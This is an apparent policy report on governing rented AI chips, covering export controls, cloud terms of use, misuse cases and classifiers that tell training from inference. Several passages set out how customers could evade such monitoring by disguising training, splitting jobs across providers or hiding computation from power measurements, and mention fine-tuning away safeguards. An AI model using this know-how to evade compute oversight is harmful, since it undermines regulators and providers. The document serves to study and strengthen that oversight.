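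On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Speedmatrix and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing the risk of diversion (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026). The next day, Malaysia's government said it would advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). This quick response suggests that American pressure can produce local cooperation against named companies. The rule gives BIS more ways to apply that pressure, since countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. However, a blacklist only names companies that officials already know about, so it would not cover a newly created one.

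Chip sellers can also put pressure on intermediaries. Nvidia has reportedly demanded that neoclouds hand over their customer lists. Such demands could work faster than a licence system, because a neocloud that refuses may lose its place in the queue for new chips. Having the lists would also give Nvidia a reason to be careful, since it could hardly deny knowing who was on them. But Nvidia can't switch off chips it has already sold, and a list of direct customers would not reveal whom those customers serve. The lists would also show Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, which companies rent its chips and might be persuaded to buy them, so neoclouds have good reason to prefer giving the information to a regulator.

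A rule on foreign data centers does nothing about chips already inside China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to between 400 and 2,100 clusters just above the new threshold. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal diversion, such as location checks or audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, which gives a dishonest operator time to move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The bill also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, and many more chips will ship in that time.

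### The Remote Access Security Act

Supporters of tighter control want a law that regulates remote access itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier version in 2024, but that bill stalled in the Senate. The current bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses controlled items over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access that is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so an operator could be liable for carelessness alone.

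The Act would also resolve how the law treats data centers in the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover. Latham & Watkins point out that the Act would not restrict anyone by itself, because BIS would still have to decide which items, users and purposes need a licence.

The Senate version mentions remote access for training models that could help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations. A licence requirement based on those uses would come much closer to safety oversight than one based on where a customer is headquartered, but it would be harder to apply because a provider can't tell from a customer's invoice what a model will be able to do.

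The Act was apparently still before the Senate in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, had just backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks said the package included export-control legislation from Senators McCormick and Cotton, both sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It would be worth checking the final text of the defence bill before relying on the Act.

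The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced in June, is more modest. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries are "simply renting what they can't buy". Legal protection for such reports would help a provider that notices misuse but fears breaching a customer's confidence, though it would do little about a provider that prefers not to look for misuse.

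### Enforcement

BIS can impose heavy penalties. Its *News and Updates* page reports that the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for illegal shipments to China. This was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. In June the German company Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of its unlicensed shipments to Huawei and its affiliates.

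Despite the large penalties, these cases are limited evidence of how well fines would work for rented compute. Both involved goods that leave shipping records, and both companies are large and easy to find. The penalty for Applied Materials also came more than three years after the last of the shipments, while a training run may finish in a few months. Fines may deter an established cloud company, but they are unlikely to deter a reseller set up for one customer.

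The new rule will also give BIS much more to examine. Its officials must judge licence applications, claims to the recommender exemption, and chains of ownership that cross several countries. They must do so for a rule they did not write. BIS's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

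### What supporters and critics expect

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports the Remote Access Security Act, says that American chips in data centers outside China are fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, so losing access to rented chips could hurt them considerably. Because Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, slowing them down might also give defenders more time before open models match closed ones.

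Critics have different complaints. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt argues for keeping chip controls out of the defence bill and for protecting US technology without harming the chip industry. The rule may expose the weakness of Malaysian data center projects that depend on Chinese demand, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

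The H200 policy also makes the American position look inconsistent. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS will consider allowing sales of the H200 to China while restricting the rental of similar chips, even though rental leaves the United States with more control.

Heim and Egan raise the objection most relevant to safety, that broad restrictions would push China towards its own suppliers. American rules cover many chips made abroad with US technology, but they become less effective if Huawei and others can make enough good chips without American help. If a Chinese developer switches from renting chips in Norway to using Chinese chips at home, regulators outside China also lose sight of it.

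## Telling what rented chips are being used for

To verify a customer's claim to the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, or the purpose stated in a customer check, a provider has to find out what the chips are doing. With workload classification, the provider tries to infer this without reading the customer's code or data.

### What a provider can measure

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposed that cloud providers use the method, sorts the available information into layers. Data center monitoring adds power draw and traffic between machines to the billing records, and chip readings show how busy the processors and memory are. Six providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect such technical data already to improve their services. Chip readings are harder to get from "bare-metal" machines, where the customer runs all the software.

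Training leaves different traces from inference because it involves extra work. After the model has processed the input, training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and then an update that changes the parameters. Machines that train one model together must also combine their results before each update. A provider can look for this cycle step by step:

1. Work out from the billing records the largest job the customer could have run. This rules out large-scale training for most customers.
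2. Check how the chips are connected. Training a large model needs fast links between machines, while a small model can answer requests on one machine.
3. Measure the traffic on those links. Training produces heavy exchanges that recur with every update. In inference, the traffic depends on the requests and on whether the model is spread over several machines.
4. Measure the traffic to the internet. A training run exchanges little with the outside world, while a chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day.
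5. Follow power draw and chip activity over time. Training keeps chips steadily busy, with a brief dip at each update, when the processors wait for memory. Inference usually rises and falls with demand.
6. Compare the result with the customer's own description of the work.

Training and inference can differ widely in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power, while inference stayed about 21% below it. But no single signal is decisive. A company that processes millions of documents overnight may keep its chips as busy as a training run would. The most direct evidence of training would be parameters changing in the chips' memory, but providers could not observe this when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

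Even a perfect classifier would identify only the activity, not its purpose. Fine-tuning on medical records and fine-tuning on hacking manuals produce the same cycle, and a chip draws similar power whether the model is explaining how to cook a meal or make a poison. Classification is therefore useful mainly for rules that depend on the type and amount of computation, such as a training-compute threshold. It may not help much with the recommender exemption, because the experiments below distinguish training from other work but not recommender systems from language models.

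### How well classifiers work

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites earlier classifiers that were about 95% accurate on research computers, and warns that a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm leads to a report to a regulator. Three experiments from 2026 had better results.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to recognise AI training from nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, that Nvidia chips can provide without slowing down. They took each reading once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). An operator who controls a machine's software could falsify such readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cable (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used a similar probe but gave the software examples only of work the operator had declared,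 and it flagged anything that looked different (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

| Experiment | Hardware and work | Main result | False alarms | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 Nvidia chip models; 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of non-training samples | 43% detection of one unfamiliar disguise |
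| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 930 five-second recordings, 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy on models absent from the classifier's training | The 3% of errors include some | 48–88% detection of light fine-tuning mixed with inference |
| Kimpson | One H200; 23.4 hours, one small language model | At least 99.9% of hidden-training samples flagged | One alarm in 8.8 hours | Flagged all prompt processing when the examples omitted it |

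When hidden training is rare, a false-alarm rate of 3% can mean that most alarms are wrong. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as inference, and ten of them are really training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would catch nearly all ten but would also flag about 306 real inference jobs, so about 97% of the alarms would be wrong. Their rates apply to 30-second samples. A provider could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row, but only if the classifier does not keep making the same error for the whole job.

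The classifier worked well on unfamiliar hardware when it had been trained on a good variety of chips. Rahman and Tajdari left each chip model out of the training data in turn, and the classifier still labeled more than 99% of undisguised samples from that model correctly. But a classifier trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data center chips. Disguised training on several chips at once was easy to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the chips had to communicate with each other. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, although the largest machines tested had only eight chips.

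Unfamiliar but legitimate work is a bigger problem. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, "inference" meant reading a prompt without generating an answer, which leaves out much of what a chatbot does. When Kimpson applied a version of their classifier trained on examples of disguised training, it labelled every sample of ordinary prompt processing as training. The version trained without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of the samples but missed one kind of disguised training. A provider could not have known in advance which error it would get.

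Kimpson's own method avoids having to anticipate every disguise, but the operator has to declare every kind of work and the verifier has to record good examples of each. Examples from one day of normal inference were a poor guide to other days, and the method flagged 29% of the samples from those days. The low number of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Zero false alarms in half an hour of inference is statistically compatible with a rate of as many as six an hour, which would be unworkable across thousands of chips.

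An alarm from this method means only that the work differs from the declaration. The alarm went off almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, and also when a training program discarded every update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder still. The basic relation is

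energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

An outside meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, so the same total fits many different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some other formats faster.) That is a theoretical worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% in a demonstration. They could lower the worst-case figure to about 6% only by assuming, among other things, that the verifier could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's operating conditions. A provider has an advantage over an outside inspector because its billing records already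 give it an upper limit on the amount of computation.

### Work that escapes detection

A customer can divide a large job among several accounts or providers so that no part looks large. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a rule with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potentially training. Providers would then add up each customer's flagged jobs over time, including those at other companies, and inspect the customer if the total is too high. If the law applies from 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist would start counting jobs at 10^24 FLOP, which about 390 H100s could reach in 30 days at their rated 16-bit speed.

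The proposal depends on providers reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body, with an identifier that shows when two accounts belong to one customer. It also assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly argues that a developer whose model needs ten times the threshold would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips to stay below it at each one. Both arguments are sound for the largest runs. At a lower threshold, the customer could choose among dozens of neoclouds, and the rule would flag every sizeable inference platform as potentially training. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, which is reasonable only while there are few customers to inspect.

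Training across distant sites weakens another signal, the data traffic between machines. After every step, machines that train a model together normally exchange about as much data as the model contains. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, that is 140 gigabytes. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 reduced the communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters and four groups of eight chips. Seferis and Fist expect that the exchanges in a frontier run would still be large and regular enough to notice. They concede that detection would fail if the sites could train almost independently and combine their results at the end.

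A provider could also make such training impractical by limiting the chips' outside bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only enough outside bandwidth for text. At 10% utilisation, 128 H100s could process roughly 90,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, or about 0.4 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. Sending one 140-gigabyte update at that speed would take more than four days. But the limit would inconvenience customers who generate video, and it would not prevent small jobs. The same 128 chips could do the fine-tuning job described earlier, on a billion tokens, in a little over two hours without sending anything out.

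Fine-tuning and inference are the hardest uses to police. A provider could detect every such job and still not know which customers were removing a model's safeguards or asking for dangerous help, because finding out requires inspecting the data, prompts or outputs.

Classification also relies on a provider that wants to know how its chips are being used. Google and Meta own the chips that their AI labs use, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a company in this position has reason to overlook its own violations. The paper suggests direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

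### Confidential computing and proofs about workloads

Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data while a chip is processing it, inside a protected area that the provider's software cannot read. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is renting and can measure their power use and network traffic from outside. But it may lose some measurements taken inside the machine, and it can no longer inspect the code or data to resolve a doubtful case, even with a court order.

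The same hardware could let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer ran a particular safety test. The developer runs an agreed program inside the protected area. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs the fingerprint and the test result with a secret key built into the hardware. The regulator checks the signature and learns the result, but not the model's parameters. The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed program, and needs some assurance that the tested model is the one the developer will use.

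Nvidia's H100 has a protected area of this kind, and several cloud providers sell confidential computing, but proofs about whole training runs are much less mature. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets a client check whether a provider fine-tuned a model on the agreed data and settings. It processes the model in pieces because the whole model may not fit in protected memory. The system protects customers from a dishonest provider, so oversight of customers would need a version that checks the customer instead.

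Other methods also have gaps. Tamper-resistant chip readings would make results like Rahman and Tajdari's reliable against a dishonest chip owner, but Kimpson and colleagues report that such readings do not yet exist. Proofs of training need the operator's cooperation. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, can confirm that a model produced an answer, but an operator can pass some of these tests with little computation by using a "hollow" model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing measurements for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center, so that a secure computer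 can check the traffic later without showing its content to the inspector. This would make it harder to smuggle out the results of hidden work but would not directly prevent the work.

A proof about one job also leaves the customer's other chip time unexplained. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours. If the customer accounts for 90% of them, the remaining 72,000 are far too few to train a frontier model but enough for about 240 fine-tuning jobs like the one in the earlier example. For now, such proofs are more useful for clearing customers who want to cooperate than for catching those who don't.

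### What to do about an alarm

Since most alarms are likely to be false, a provider should begin with the least harmful response and go further only if the evidence gets stronger:

1. Repeat the measurement, and check it against the billing records and the customer's declaration.
2. Ask the customer to explain, as a bank does with an unusual payment, and set a deadline.
3. If the explanation does not fit, ask for evidence, such as a signed proof from the hardware or a review by an independent auditor.
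4. Refuse additional chips, or reduce the current number, while the inquiry continues.
5. Suspend the job in question, and close the account only if the customer has clearly broken the law or the contract.
6. Report the case to the authorities when the law requires it or when serious suspicion remains.

A provider should cut off an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm before investigating. The type of work should also affect the decision to suspend. Pausing a training run mainly causes delay, since the run can usually resume from its last saved copy. Suspending inference affects the customer's own users right away, and they may include hospital staff.

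At the earlier rate of $6 per chip-hour, a one-day suspension would waste about $4.3 million in rent for 30,000 chips and about $1,150 for eight, though a start-up might lose far more if its product stopped working. Rahman and Tajdari note that users of a classifier can choose the confidence level at which it raises an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a provider would probably want fewer, to avoid driving away lawful customers. A mistaken report to the government is harder to undo than a mistaken suspension, for which the provider can refund the rent, and it may leave a customer under suspicion without knowing why.

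## Writing and enforcing cloud providers' terms of use

A provider that suspects a customer of misusing its chips needs the right to investigate and, if necessary, cut the customer off. That right normally comes from the contract, mainly the acceptable-use policy.

### What the policies prohibit

The largest cloud companies have general rules for everything customers do with their services, and stricter rules for the AI services they run themselves. The general policy of AWS (2021) prohibits six things, including illegal activity, violating other people's rights and breaking into computer systems. A later policy from AWS (2025) also prohibits disinformation, sexual images of people who have not consented, and attempts to get around safety filters, but only on AI services "that we provide". Someone who uses an open-weight model through Amazon Bedrock must therefore follow both policies, but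 only the general policy appears to apply if they install the same model on a rented machine.

Microsoft makes the same division. Its Product Terms contain a short list of general prohibitions. The code of conduct for its AI services is much longer and prohibits uses ranging from erotic chatbots to facial recognition for American police departments. Google also has separate rules for its own generative AI, but Google Cloud's general policy prohibits "Non-consensual Explicit Imagery", as did the previous version (Google Cloud, 2026). The prohibition therefore covers a customer's own image model on rented chips. Oracle's Bahamas subsidiary uses a contract with a single list of prohibitions for all services (Oracle, 2023).

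Smaller providers also tend to have one general policy. CoreWeave, a neocloud, has an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) that works alongside its *Terms of Service* (2022), and Nebius, another neocloud, has an *Acceptable use policy*. On a marketplace, customers rent chips that belong to many owners. San Francisco Compute publishes its marketplace's rules in its *Terms of Service* (2025), and TensorDock publishes its rules in its *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024).

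| Provider and date of text | Decisive words on use | Covers a customer's own model on rented chips? | What the provider may inspect | What it may do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, general rules, July 2021 and May 2026 | "any illegal or fraudulent activity" | Yes | Information it requests from the customer | Remove content or suspend service, usually after two business days' notice |
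| AWS, AI policy, January 2025 | "non-consensual sexual imagery" | No, only AWS's AI services | Information on intended uses, on request | Same as the general policy |
| Microsoft, general rules, undated (July 2026 text) | "to violate the rights of others" | Yes | No inspection right in the acceptable-use clause | Suspend as far as necessary, usually with notice |
| Microsoft, AI code, April 2025 | "erotic, pornographic, or otherwise sexually explicit" | No, only Microsoft's AI services | Requests and output, with automated classifiers | Limit or end access |
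| Google Cloud, undated (June 2026 text) | "Non-consensual Explicit Imagery" | Yes | No inspection right in the policy | Suspend or terminate |
| Oracle, June 2023 | "cause damage or injury to any person or property" | Yes | Its own services, but not software the customer brings | Remove content, suspend or terminate |
| CoreWeave, September 2021 and June 2022 | "any unlawful or abusive purpose" | Yes | Any information it reasonably needs to enforce its terms | Block traffic, remove content, suspend or terminate |
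| Nebius, March 2025 | "illegal, harmful or fraudulent activities" | Yes | Content after a complaint; copies of a machine's memory after a breach | Suspend or delete without notice |
| San Francisco Compute, November 2025 | "unlawful, fraudulent, offensive or obscene activity" | Yes | Customer data | Suspend or terminate immediately |
| TensorDock, June 2024 | "unlawful or promotes unlawful activities" | Yes | Customer data, when it reports a suspected breach | Suspend, terminate or delete data |

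The general policies apply to any use of the provider's services, including running a customer's own model on a rented machine. But none of them has a rule about which models a customer may train, modify or run. Using a model to break into someone's computer would violate every policy in the table. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests is generally lawful, so a customer could prepare for an attack without clearly breaching most of these contracts.

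CoreWeave and TensorDock both prohibit security research on their machines without written permission. Read literally, this rule would stop a hospital's security team from using a rented chip to look for flaws in its own software.

All eight providers except Google explicitly restrict or forbid cryptocurrency mining in these documents. Nebius reserves the right to take "any technical and organizational measures" to limit it. Mining can cost a provider money directly, for instance when someone mines with free trial credit, whereas harmful use of a model usually harms people other than the provider.

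The published terms may not apply to the largest customers. A contract that CoreWeave negotiated with a large customer, apparently Meta, attaches its own acceptable-use policy as an exhibit. An overseer would have to ask for the contract to learn which terms bind such a customer.

### From a complaint to termination

Procedures differ among providers, but a case usually goes through these steps:

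1. Someone complains. AWS asks for the web address of abusive content and a reason for the complaint. For an attack, it wants network logs that show the addresses, ports and times.
2. The provider checks the complaint and contacts the customer. Under the Service Terms of AWS (2026), the customer must supply information that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance. Google emails the owner of the project.
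3. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, the provider removes the content or suspends the service. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down running work and locks users out. Providers can skip the warning in an emergency.
4. The customer can appeal. Google usually answers within two business days, and TensorDock may restore an account once the customer has corrected the violation.
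5. The provider ends the contract. Oracle can do this if a customer has not corrected a material breach within 30 days of written notice, while San Francisco Compute can do it at once.

These deadlines work reasonably well for a website, whose owner wants to keep it online, but badly for a short computing job. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example takes 37 hours, so a customer who received AWS's notice at the start could finish and download the model before two business days had passed. AWS can act without notice against illegal content, but fine-tuning is rarely illegal in itself.

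The payment terms also affect how willing a provider is to act on a breach. After a material breach, CoreWeave may cancel a prepaid order but must refund the unused months, less a charge for the time already used, which gives it a reason to overlook breaches. Oracle's customers still owe everything left on a terminated order. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated tracker of contract terms, reports that Google gave itself the right in September 2026 to bill a full month's use after "Customer Malfeasance", such as dishonesty or evading usage limits. Terms that let a provider keep or collect money after a breach give it a reason to find breaches too readily.

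### Why providers wait for complaints

Most providers promise to do very little to look for violations. CoreWeave and TensorDock reserve the right to investigate but accept "no obligation" to do so, and Nebius is "not obliged to monitor" its customers' content. Oracle continuously monitors its services for violations, but it excludes software that customers bring with them, which would include an open-weight model. Microsoft's automated classifiers run only on its AI services (the next section covers this kind of filtering).

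Providers normally can't see what a rented machine is computing, and many customers would leave a provider that read their data. Searching for violations also costs money, and a provider that promised to do it could face claims from victims whenever it missed one.

Waiting for complaints works when a harmful use leaves public evidence or has a victim who can identify the host. For example, a company under attack can send AWS its network logs. But when a customer privately removes a model's safeguards, nobody outside knows about it to report it.

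On a marketplace, it may also be hard to tell whom to complain to. Nanos, Nishball and Patel note in *Vast.ai* that the Vast.ai marketplace generally describes only a machine's location, not the company behind it. San Francisco Compute gives no warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of its customers.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In May 2025, after staff protests, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. On 6 August, The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025), the investigation alleged that an Israeli intelligence unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store and analyse huge numbers of intercepted civilian phone calls.

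Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. It confirmed that its standard terms prohibited storing data from broad or mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within the ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

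The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and did not read the ministry's data. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, according to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025). Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

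Microsoft disabled specific Israel Defense Ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but did not end all its business with the ministry. Microsoft's review was still under way, according to Crouse (2025), *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

A provider can evidently confirm a serious breach without opening a customer's files. But Microsoft took 50 days to act after the article appeared, and it needed journalists to tell it what to look for. Very few customers are investigated by three newsrooms with sources inside the organisation. Pressure from employees probably also mattered. Windows Central reports that the group No Azure for Apartheid had disrupted company events and that Microsoft had fired five people in connection with the protests.

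The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to AWS. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Microsoft's decision and wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments. EFF says neither gave a substantive answer.

### Websites that make fake nude images

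Providers have less excuse for waiting to act when the customer advertises the misuse. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined 85 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery (keeping copies of a site's pages on servers near its visitors) for 62 of them. Google's sign-in system worked on 54. The sites averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month over six months, and Indicator estimated that they might be earning up to $36 million a year.

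Amazon told WIRED, which reported the findings, that it acts quickly when it receives reports of violations. Google said that some of the sites broke its terms and that it was taking action. Neither company said how many sites had lost service, so it is hard to judge how much the investigation achieved.

The researchers found these sites without access to private data. A provider could do the same by regularly searching the web for such services and checking the results against its customer list. This would cost little and would not intrude on anyone's privacy, so the usual reasons for waiting do not apply.

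Indicator's counts do not show where the image models ran. A site may keep its web pages with one company and rent chips from another, or send each photograph to an inference platform. If the web host drops the site, it goes offline until its owner finds another host, but the model keeps working. To have a lasting effect, investigators therefore need to trace the company that runs the model, as well as those that provide hosting, sign-in and payments.

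The wording of the terms can also leave gaps. AWS names non-consensual sexual imagery only in its AI policy, so it would have to rely on its general rules about illegality and other people's rights to act against a site running its own model. CoreWeave prohibits "disseminating" sexual depictions without consent, but a site that gives each image only to the person who requested it could argue that this is not dissemination.

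### What the law requires of hosts

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects hosts from liability whether or not they remove users' material. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and the section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The definition of an online service is broad enough to include a company that lets many users reach a server.

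The main exceptions are federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and some claims about sex trafficking. A separate law protects hosts from copyright claims only if they remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. A host that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it, but has no duty to search for it.

Section 230 is an imperfect fit for rented chips because it concerns information, not computing. If a customer's model generates an illegal image, the customer is more naturally seen as the source than the company that owns the chips. A company that runs the model itself may share responsibility for creating the image, but courts have not settled this.

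The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that publish users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty would normally not apply to a company that only rents out chips, and it might not apply to a site that makes images but does not publish them.

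The EU's Digital Services Act makes a host's protection depend on what the host knows. Cloud computing and web hosting both count as hosting. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. It must offer an electronic way to submit notices, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The person complaining explains why the content is illegal and gives its exact location, normally with a name, an email address and a statement of good faith.
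2. The host confirms receipt and makes a timely, careful and objective decision.
3. It tells the person who complained what it decided and how to challenge the decision.
4. If it restricts the content or the account, it also gives the customer its reasons.

A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Hosts must also alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. Hosts may investigate voluntarily without losing their protection for that reason alone, but they have some incentive not to, because whatever they find counts as knowledge and they must act on it.

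The European procedure suits public web pages better than it suits AI models. A model on a private rented machine has no public address to put in a notice, and fine-tuning it may produce no illegal content. So neither legal system requires a provider to find out what its customers' models do.

### Clauses that would make the terms enforceable

Better contracts could fix some of these weaknesses without any change in the law. These clauses would help most:

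1. **Scope.** The AI rules should apply to any model that a customer trains, modifies or runs on the provider's chips, whoever made it.
2. **Specific prohibitions.** A ban on "offering a service that makes sexual images of real people without their consent" leaves less to argue about than a ban on "harmful" use. Microsoft's AI code has an exception for building and testing safety systems, and a similar one should protect authorised security research.
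3. **Questions with a deadline.** The customer should state its purpose when it places a large order and answer later questions within a fixed time. AWS already requires cooperation but sets no deadline for it.
4. **Limited inspection.** The provider could use billing and network records freely, but should open content only after recording a specific suspicion, preferably through an independent auditor. Nebius's right to copy a machine's memory after "any violation" is too broad, since the copy could contain patient records or a company's model.
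5. **Resellers.** Anyone who resells the chips, or serves other people from them, should have to impose the same terms and keep records of its own customers.
6. **Pausing a job.** The provider should be able to pause a suspicious job while the customer answers, and preserve the data instead of deleting it. Otherwise a short job will finish before the deadline.
7. **Payment.** A neutral third party could hold the disputed fees until someone has decided an appeal, so that the provider neither gains nor loses by suspending a customer.

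These clauses would still depend on the provider choosing to enforce them, because a victim or a regulator usually can't enforce a contract between two companies. Governments and other large buyers could make such terms a condition of their own cloud contracts, and ask for yearly figures on complaints, suspensions and successful appeals.

### Whether companies should decide what is lawful

Stronger terms would give private companies more power over what people may do with computers. A cloud company may misjudge the law or give in to political pressure, and it may be competing with the customer it cuts off. Current terms already give providers wide discretion. CoreWeave can act against uses its policy does not describe, and San Francisco Compute can suspend someone for "offensive" activity, which could cover much lawful art and politics.

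Smith's memo on the Israeli unit gives the usual reply, that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell and to whom. This is persuasive when the customer is a small start-up that can rent eight chips elsewhere the same afternoon. It is much less persuasive when the customer needs a hundred thousand chips, because few companies have that many and their refusal would amount to a ban. Refusing service therefore works best against large customers, but private discretion is also most dangerous for them.

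Providers can reasonably act without waiting for a court when conduct is plainly illegal or violates a narrow, published rule, as long as they give reasons and someone outside the original decision hears the appeal. Courts take months, and a site that makes fake nudes can harm thousands of people in that time. Legislatures should settle the contested cases, such as which armed forces may use AI and for what. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to apply their terms with due regard for fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. In the United States, customers mostly have only the rights in a contract that the provider wrote.

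## Moderating requests on platforms that run open-weight models

An inference platform can do more than a company that rents out chips, which mostly waits for complaints. This is because the platform runs the model itself and is often the only outsider that can read requests to an open-weight model.

In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference, Ansari (2026) points out that training-compute thresholds do not require platforms that run open-weight models to check requests. Whether anyone checks a request depends on the platform's policy and, often, on a setting the customer controls.

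### From sign-up to suspension

A platform that moderates thoroughly takes six steps:

1. It checks who is opening the account. An email address and a means of payment are often enough.
2. It runs a safety classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text, on each prompt. The platform can block a flagged prompt or just label it.
3. It runs a classifier on the answer too, since an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous reply.
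4. It logs the request. The log may hold only the account, time, model and number of tokens, or it may include the text.
5. It reviews the account's history for patterns that no single request reveals.
6. It warns, slows down or suspends the customer, and reports serious cases to the authorities.

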